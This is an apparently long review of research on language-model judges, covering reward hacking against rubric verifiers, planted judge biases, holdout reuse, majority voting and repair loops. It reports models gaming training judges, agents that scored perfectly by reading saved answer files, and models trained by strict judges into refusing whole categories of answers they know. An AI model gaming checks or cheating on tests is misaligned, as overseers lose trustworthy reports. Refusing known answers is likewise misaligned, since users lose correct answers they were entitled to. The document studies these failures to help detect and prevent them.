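A separate experiment on code left the generator's reasoning on and involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge picked one program per problem as the best. Hidden tests determined whether the programs worked.

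When the same 1.7B model was the judge, it approved about 47% of randomly picked programs, and 27% of all the randomly picked programs worked. Of the programs it picked from 16, it approved about 88%, but only 29% worked. The gap between the approval rate and the share that worked grew from 20 points to 59, with almost no benefit to the user. Zhou then had judges of different sizes sketch their own solution before scoring each program. The table gives the gap after selection from 16, in percentage points.

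| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 23 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong. A program that resembled one of them was no more likely to work, and the judge came from the same model as the programs, so it probably repeated their mistakes. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch did not help it. The 8B judge could solve more of the problems and did benefit, but a gap of 23 points remained. Whole-number answers could be checked with a simple match, but two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge still had to decide whether the candidate was equivalent to its own solution.

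The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model family. For the same selected programs, the Llama judge's approval rate was 11 points below the share that actually worked when it was told to be strict, and 72 points above that share with a more lenient prompt. A developer who compares judges from different families using one prompt could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a difference between the models.

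### How far the results reach

The study has one author and mostly uses small models. Suppressing the generator's reasoning was a reasonable way to study mistakes, but few developers would accept the resulting accuracy in a product. The code experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the gap appeared there with reasoning on. Several important comparisons, including training against the panel, use 128 questions per run.

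The result also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, training inflated the pass rate by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Zhou also had Qwen3-4B judge the answers from two of the inflated runs. It went from accepting 35% of wrong answers to accepting 62% in one run and 64% in the other, so Gemma's mistakes also convinced a judge from another family. When Qwen had to solve the problems itself, it accepted at most 1% of the same wrong answers. A developer who sees no inflation in one training run can't conclude that the judge is safe, because the next run may still inflate the pass rate.

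Both successful procedures need a judge that can do the task and an answer that can be matched, but most work that people give to a revision loop has no single right answer. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before it sees the work, but leaves this for future research.

For the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol, the judge might first write that a good reply must say whether most adults can take the two together, give the usual dose and the daily maximum, and warn about cold remedies that contain paracetamol. The final answer in the invented loop, which only sends the person to a doctor or pharmacist, would fail every item. The judge could no longer object to the doses in round two, because its own list required them.

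A judge with the same habits as the generator might still put "advise the user to see a doctor" at the top of its list and leave out the doses. Someone also has to decide whether a reply meets each item, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favour their own family even when a program could check the criteria. The closest available evidence comes from the code results, where committing first cut the 8B judge's gap by about 40%. Before relying on such a judge, a developer could have it write lists for a sample of real questions and ask pharmacists what the lists leave out.

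## Medical and science rubrics: a final grader kept out of training

Developers already commonly train models with rubrics like those Zhou suggests. They give each criterion a weight, a language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained models this way and evaluated them with three judges whose verdicts never affected the training.

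### The verifiers and the held-out panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and one with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to use. The held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers the verifier did, against the same rubrics.

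GPT-4o-mini was the weaker verifier. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

The researchers also compared all the graders with human experts on a separate set of older GPT-4 answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and the panel's unanimous verdict scored about 80, so combining the three judges did not improve agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel is not clearly right. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

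### Credits that the whole panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint, and defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. All three judges reject four of them, one or two judges reject another three, and no judge rejects the rest. The rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is 40%. The researchers call it a lower bound because it leaves out any wrong credit that at least one judge accepts, which may include some of the three disputed ones. It is a lower bound only if the three judges rarely make the same wrong rejection. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong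 far more often than independent judges would have been, so this assumption needs checking.

With GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions with the weak verifier, their exploitation rates rose about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

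The rate is a share of new credits, so part of the rise may only reflect genuine improvements running out. The panel's scores suggest they were. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising.

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 bad credits and had GPT-5.4 explain each one. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For the headache question, a verifier might pass an answer that gives only the daily maximum when the criterion also asks for a warning about cold remedies. In another 35%, the verifier inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to the requirement. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many bad credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly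 the same proportions. Both models come from OpenAI, so this doesn't show whether a verifier from another developer would make different mistakes.

### Knowing when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak verifier | HealthBench score, strong verifier |
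|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but its figures give 19%. Stopping at the peak would have saved 0.015 points. Training to the end with the strong verifier gained another 0.023, so in this case a better verifier helped more than stopping at the right time.

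A developer who can afford only the weak verifier can't use its score to tell when performance peaked, because that score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint in every run. The panel's score did show the peak, but it required calls to three expensive models at each checkpoint.

The researchers therefore propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. It uses the probabilities that the trained model itself assigns to each token. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers per question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it:

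gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the average log-probability per token is −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, the gap is −0.3, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as likely (e^0.3). As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. Those ordinary answers had plenty of room to improve, because the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel on medical questions when it had the rubric, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-verifier run scored without it.

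The gap tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the weak-verifier medical runs with three sizes of model, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, while choosing by the verifier's score lowered it by 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap was the better guide, though stopping late did little harm on this measure. The team ran each configuration once, so these results don't show how much the peak moves between runs.

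### What the rubric leaves out

The self-internalization gap and the panel's score both measure progress towards the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, neither will register the omission.

To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three judges compare answers from the original model and the final medical model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. A majority of the judges picked a winner under both procedures on 432 questions, and on 304 of these, the majority favoured the trained model when using the rubric and the original when not.

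The judges without the rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Answers went from meeting 26% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, the largest increase of any category. A typical safety-disclaimer criterion is met if the answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider, as the last version of the headache answer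 did.

A better verifier reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In science, even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the judges without the rubric preferred the trained model on only 38% of questions.

Some of the drop in ratings is probably due to the judges' prompt, which included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong. Nobody asked doctors or patients which answers they preferred, and some might have valued the more complete ones.

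The strong-verifier run's HealthBench score rose by almost half, but this also looks less like independent confirmation because HealthBench gives 76% of its rubric weight to including things. When the judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric, they rated the trained model slightly lower overall than the original (4.41 versus 4.64).

A final grader that uses the critic's criteria can therefore approve a worse answer, even if it is a different model and was kept out of training. It needs a different description of a good answer, or only the question and the two versions to compare.

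### A held-out judge with different rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work at Scale AI, changed both the judge and the criteria. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from other collections, whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training ones. GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The held-out judge cost 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for evaluation.

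In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The held-out judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, the held-out score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Many late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge can't explain why one score falls as the other rises. But they acknowledge that their test can't rule out a held-out judge whose errors change along with the answers, which could produce the same curves.

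The proposed remedy is to drop a new random share of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped. Within a step, the grader scores all 16 answers to a question against the same reduced rubric.

If training drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's average lead over the other answers only shrinks by a constant factor, which the training method cancels out. The variance of its lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of its squared leads on the individual criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three. Both lead by 3 in total, but with f = 0.5 the variances are 2.25 and 0.75. The reward for the one-criterion answer is noisier, so the model should learn from it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

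The table gives the held-out judge's scores. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
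| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually reduced the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the ordinary model's peak score was higher than the late averages of the models with dropout. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, but the developer would have needed a held-out judge to identify the peak.

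Most of these figures come from one training run each. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is almost the same as the score without dropout. Differences of two or three points in the medical rows could therefore be due to chance. The 8B model's science gains are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

### Biases planted in the judge

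In these experiments, nobody knows exactly which of the training judge's errors the model exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a specific format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one from HealthBench and one on following instructions.

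Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues marked its start as the step when the biased scores had clearly diverged from the ordinary scores and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 |
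| Instructions | Format | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 |

The same model began to game the judge between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias, so a fixed limit on training steps would have been far too late for some biases and needlessly early for others. Within each set of tasks, the model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it, because ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good answers. A model whose good answers rarely contain self-praise, for example, takes longer to start using it to raise its score.

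The harm showed up on HealthBench, where the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. It did not show up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. The instruction-trained model scored 10.5 there after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 8.5 after training without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features. A held-out judge that favours the same features as the training judge would not have revealed the harm.

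They also built an agent that looks for gaming in the training records without access to the ordinary judge's separate score or the list of planted biases. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and counts how often that shortcut appears. Its estimate of when gaming began was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the format run. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained gaming, this comparison can't measure the rate of false alarms. The planted biases were simple features that an agent can count, and gaps in a rubric may not be so simple to count.

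### How a held-out judge wears out

If a developer uses a held-out judge to decide when to stop training, the judge's scores influence the result. The judge is then no longer strictly held out, even if the model never trains on its verdicts.

The same problem arises in data analysis. Researchers commonly fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest, called the holdout. The test is valid if the model doesn't depend on the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how the test stops being valid when researchers look at the result, change something and test again. One of its examples is using the holdout to check a stopping condition.

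Each peak score in the Rubric Dropout table is the highest of 30 evaluations. If all 30 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would overstate the model's quality by about 2 points on average. Successive checkpoints are tested on the same questions and give similar answers, so the real overstatement is probably smaller.

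The risk grows with the amount of information the holdout releases. Dwork and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose any analysis chosen without looking at the holdout has at most a probability β of giving a misleading result. If the researcher then receives k yes-or-no answers from the holdout, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, which can lead to at most 2ᵏ different analyses. The probability of a misleading result is then at most 2ᵏβ. If β is one in a million, ten answers raise the bound to about 0.1%. Twenty raise it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and a researcher who isn't trying to fit the holdout will usually do much better.

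The same reasoning explains why stopping on a judge's score is much safer than training on its verdicts. Choosing one of 30 checkpoints conveys at most about five bits (log₂ 30). In the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, the training judge checked 16 answers to each question against about 30 criteria, giving around 480 yes-or-no verdicts per question at every step. But the information from stopping decisions adds up when a developer repeats the whole run with different settings and keeps the best. Yang and colleagues compared five dropout rates on the medical questions using the same held-out judge that supplies their results, which probably makes the best rate look slightly better than it is.

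Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a method that keeps a holdout usable for longer. The researcher submits a measurement, and the program checks whether its average on the holdout is close to its average on the training data. If so, the researcher learns only that the two agree. If not, the program returns a number with random noise added. The number of measurements it can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of mismatches it can report grows only with the square of that size. A developer could similarly have a program report only when the held-out and training judges diverge by more than a set amount.

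The guarantee would carry over only partly, because it covers overfitting to a particular sample of questions. A developer can also fix that overfitting by collecting new questions, but new questions would not remove a judge's consistent errors. Repeated decisions based on the judge's scores would favour whatever it scores too highly.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the theory to language models that search for programs. It reports that leading models exploited the evaluation even though nobody had prompted them to attack it. It also draws a comparison with computerised exams, which control how often each question appears because an exposed question stops measuring ability.

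### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Wahi's field report on self-improving agents describes a case in which the judge itself was optimised. The judge scored code from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. The judge exactly matched the reference on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

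If the judge still matched on 12 of the original 15 directories, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain all of this drop. Senior engineers scored the original 15, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the mismatches may come from that model's mistakes. The 51.9% is also slightly favourable, because Wahi tested six versions of the judge on all 54 directories and this was the best result. It matched on 28 directories, compared with 23 to 25 for the other five.

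When improving other prompts, Wahi's system splits the test cases at the start and hides the held-out ones from every model that diagnoses, writes or reviews a change. After each round, it releases only their overall pass rate. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out rise amounts to two cases, though Wahi takes the result as evidence that the improvement generalised. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, enough to detect only a large failure.

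Wahi found an easier check by accident. One contract case had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so no honest agent could pass it. But some agents scored 47 out of 47 on the suite containing this case, because they had found saved copies of the answers. Without access to those files, one of them scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants an impossible case in test suites and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating. An agent that recognised the planted case could fail it deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

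A separate model also reviews each proposed change to a prompt before the system applies it. Over about 50 rounds, this reviewer approved six changes that lowered the pass rate when the system reran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer could not write or apply changes, but it judged only the text of each one. The system detected the damage by running the changed prompt, then restored the old version.

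## Learning when to abstain: a jury that shares one doubt

Most of the judges described so far failed by accepting bad work. A judge can also reject good work, and the user then loses a correct answer without any sign that it happened. Which error is more common depends on the checker. A language-model verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) checked 500 answers to mathematics problems, wrongly accepting 168 and wrongly rejecting 81. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39% of right ones.

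False rejections are especially harmful when the system has an easy alternative to answering. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) conducted 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They found that a few false rejections can teach a model to withhold a whole category of answers it knows.

### How a strict judge teaches refusal

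Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with several kinds of grader. A reply received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 if it was "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

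Five of the graders were small judges from different developers. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing an answer key. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the answers.

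Such a strict judge has to reject many right answers. On PopQA, a collection of factual questions, about 83% of Llama's answers were right. A judge that accepts 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), even if every answer it accepts is right. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was 0.98.

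Many of the judge's rejections were in one category, the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The training set had 17 of these questions. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Each question came up about five times, and each time Llama wrote eight replies. Training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. A correct but rejected capital scored 0 and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so training favoured refusal.

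Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously got right and 1% of the present-day ones. For Qwen, the former-state figure was 82%. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

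The trained models also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. Another judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with OLMo refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% on present-day ones.

Wrongly accepted answers spread much less. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The model had memorised those answers one question at a time. A judge's error, whether an acceptance or a rejection, spreads when it follows a pattern the model can recognise in a new question or in its own reply. For example, a grader that accepted long wrong answers made the models write longer answers to new questions too.

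### Changing only twelve verdicts

To test whether the 12 correct former-state answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the list from the Qwen judge at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers.

With all 12 accepted, Llama refused an average of 5% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 90% when all 12 were rejected. The three runs in each group ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100% respectively, so the difference is very unlikely to be noise.

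With a stricter list, copied from the Mistral judge, a few rejections were enough to raise refusals sharply. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when the list rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. The Qwen model refused 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three cases.

The effect extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those they had answered confidently and correctly. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

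These results seem to conflict with the finding by Egashira and colleagues that systematic false rejections mostly delay learning. The reward for abstaining probably explains the difference. A model whose English answers all score zero can raise its score only by trying something else, such as answering in Chinese, whereas "I don't know" gave these models a reliable 0.5.

A model can also learn to abstain too often when its checker makes no errors. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model lost points for wrong answers to school mathematics problems and scored zero for abstaining. When the penalty was so high that answering had a better expected score than abstaining only above 90% accuracy, the model abstained even on some problems it had always solved. Yue and Vance's random rejections control for this general effect of strictness.

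The evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters giving answers of a few words, with two to six runs in most conditions. A penalty also kept the models close to how they were before this training. Yue and Vance looked for the same pattern in longer replies to harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless replies did not cluster in particular categories. Yue and Vance therefore couldn't test whether a trained model would learn it.

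### A majority of five judges

A majority vote should help if the other judges accept the right answers that one judge rejects. Yue and Vance compared four of their judges in the strictest setting. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Some overlap was inevitable because each judge rejected about half of all right answers, but independent errors at the judges' individual rates would have produced an overlap of only about 44% to 64%.

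This is the same dependence that left Kohli's nine judges with about two effective votes. When Yue and Vance adjusted for how common each error was, the judges shared false rejections no more than they shared false acceptances, the error that caused Zhou's unanimous panel to fail.

The researchers then trained both models on the majority verdict of all five judges, which again accepted 35% of answers. The majority ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any single judge did. But it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and after training, Qwen refused 85% of the capitals it had known and Llama refused 95%.

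A less strict majority might have done better. Yue and Vance set a majority's threshold so that it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did when those judges accepted half of all answers. This majority rejected only two of the 12 former-state answers for one model and four for the other, compared with four to eight for the single judges. The experiment shows that a panel doesn't prevent the loss of a category at a very strict threshold. Yue and Vance did not train a model with the less strict majority, so how much a panel helps at a moderate threshold remains unknown.

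### What the overall figures conceal

The table shows Llama's results on new PopQA questions. A right answer scores 100, "I don't know" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0. The untrained model scored 80.7. "Lenient" means the threshold at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

| Grader used in training | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Score | Known former-state capitals refused |
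|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, lenient | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strictest | under 1% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Majority of five, strictest | under 1% | 65% | 67.6 | 95% |
| Model's own earlier samples | 7% | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

In the strictest setting, a developer with an answer key would notice that the model had become less useful, but the totals wouldn't show which questions accounted for the loss. Across three question sets, models trained with the strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after random rejections.

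The results at the lenient setting are more misleading. The model scores close to the untrained model and makes a third as many mistakes as at the usual threshold, but it declines to answer questions about an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it had known. Across the five runs, that share ranged from 10% to 68%. In the test with 12 changed verdicts, the models that lost the category abstained on 6% of all questions, slightly less than the 8% for those that kept it.

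A developer can look for such losses before training. Yue and Vance suggest having the judge score answers on which the untrained model's samples nearly all agree, then counting the rejections by type of question. The check needs no answer key, although some of those answers will be wrong. It depends on choosing the right categories. Questions about capitals, for example, had a low rejection rate as a whole because most concerned familiar countries.

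### How the voting rule trades one error for the other

Requiring unanimity reduces false acceptances because any judge can block an answer, but it also lets any judge block a good one. If k independent judges each reject a good answer with probability r, the panel accepts it with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, which shrinks with every added judge.

The table shows results for three independent judges that each accept 20% of bad answers and reject 10% of ordinary good ones. The last column covers a category of good answers that each judge rejects 80% of the time.

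| Rule | Bad answers accepted | Ordinary good answers rejected | Good answers in the distrusted category rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| One acceptance is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% | 51.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false acceptances but nearly triples rejections of ordinary good answers. Its discrimination is 0.72, hardly better than a single judge's 0.70, while a majority vote's is 0.87. In the distrusted category, even a majority vote does worse than a single judge, because voting amplifies an error that most judges make.

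Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, observed this trade-off with real judges. They tested every possible panel drawn from six models on 492 database queries, with a query accepted only if every judge on the panel agreed. Panels of two or three did slightly better than single judges. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, because "every extra judge is another chance to veto".

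Majorities can wrongly reject many correct answers too, mainly when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed 3,241 programs. The majority rejected 7.5% of correct programs when at least five judges agreed, but 33.7% when the vote was four to three. One correct program used a short formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. Four judges voted against it, one of them relying on its own faulty derivation.

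Shu then ran a fifth of each program's tests and let the result decide the four-to-three votes. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, although the tests were needed for only 16% of the programs. The partial tests alone were 87.6% accurate and the best single judge was 87.2% accurate, so the panel was worth keeping only if the developer needed one for another reason.

When judges are too lenient, a stricter rule can help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models judge comments on students' faulty programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. But only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so as a filter the four-vote rule would remove about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones from every 1,000. The researchers used the votes to estimate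 each model's overall accuracy, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. A developer who filters individual answers has to count both kinds of error on labelled examples before choosing a rule.

### Rewarding agreement with earlier samples

Yue and Vance also tried a grader that used neither a judge nor an answer key. Before training, they drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the grader accepted that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know".

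With this grader, Qwen refused to give 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 11%. Averaged over both models and three question sets, their score was 0.2 points lower than that of models trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher).

The threshold still mattered. When all 32 samples had to agree, the models refused to answer 24% and 59% of the questions about capitals, even though the samples came from one model. A threshold of 20 was too low for the Qwen model on one question set, where it was so overconfident that 29 samples had to agree before its answers were right half the time. At that threshold, it scored 3.4 points below the answer-key version. Setting the threshold well therefore requires some labelled questions.

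This method also does not always beat a judge. At the lenient threshold, Llama lost only 3% of the capitals with the Gemma judge and 7% with the OLMo judge, compared with 11% with its own samples. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, neither model lost any capitals, and the judge scored 2.0 points higher on average than the models' own samples.

A model's samples can replace an answer key if their mistakes have little in common. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared how majority votes and correct answers would change five models during mathematics training. The expected changes pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. Reversing 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it. In a batch of B questions, unrelated errors add up in proportion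 to √B, while the useful signal grows in proportion to B. Errors that follow a rule, like the rejections of former-state capitals, grow as fast as the signal.

Yue and Vance fixed the accepted answers before training. When the vote is recalculated during training, a model can learn to satisfy it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that prolonged training with a recalculated vote made answers more consistent while accuracy collapsed. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for an unrelated physics problem, and earned the full reward both times because all its samples agreed.

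## Verify-and-repair loops: when another round does harm

A false rejection does more harm when the loop then rewrites the rejected output. The rewrite can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which the checker may then accept. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, modelled this with the rate at which revisions fix bad outputs and the rate at which they spoil good ones. They used the model to decide when a loop should stop.

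### Fixing and breaking

Suppose a repairer turns a bad output into a good one with probability a, and a good output into a bad one with probability b. If a share q of the outputs is good and the repairer rewrites all of them, the share afterwards is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

The share stops changing when the repairer breaks as many outputs as it fixes, which happens at q = a / (a + b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the limit is 0.75. On a hard task where half of the first drafts are good, the share of good drafts rises to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 over three rounds. On an easy task where 90% are good, the same repairer lowers the share to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78. Each round closes 40% (a + b) of the gap to the limit, whether the share starts above or below it.

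A cap of three rounds therefore adds 20 percentage points on the hard task and subtracts 12 on the easy one. The repairer is equally reliable on both, but the easy task has more good outputs to break and fewer bad ones to fix. For the same reason, a developer who switches to a better generator without changing the rest of the loop could turn a useful cap into a harmful one.

### Acceptance can rise while quality falls

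If the checker's error rates stay fixed, its acceptance rate follows from the share of good outputs:

acceptance rate = false acceptance rate + discrimination × q

As long as discrimination is positive, acceptance and quality rise and fall together. Acceptance can rise while quality falls only if the checker's error rates drift. The table shows both situations for the easy task, with a false rejection rate of 20% throughout.

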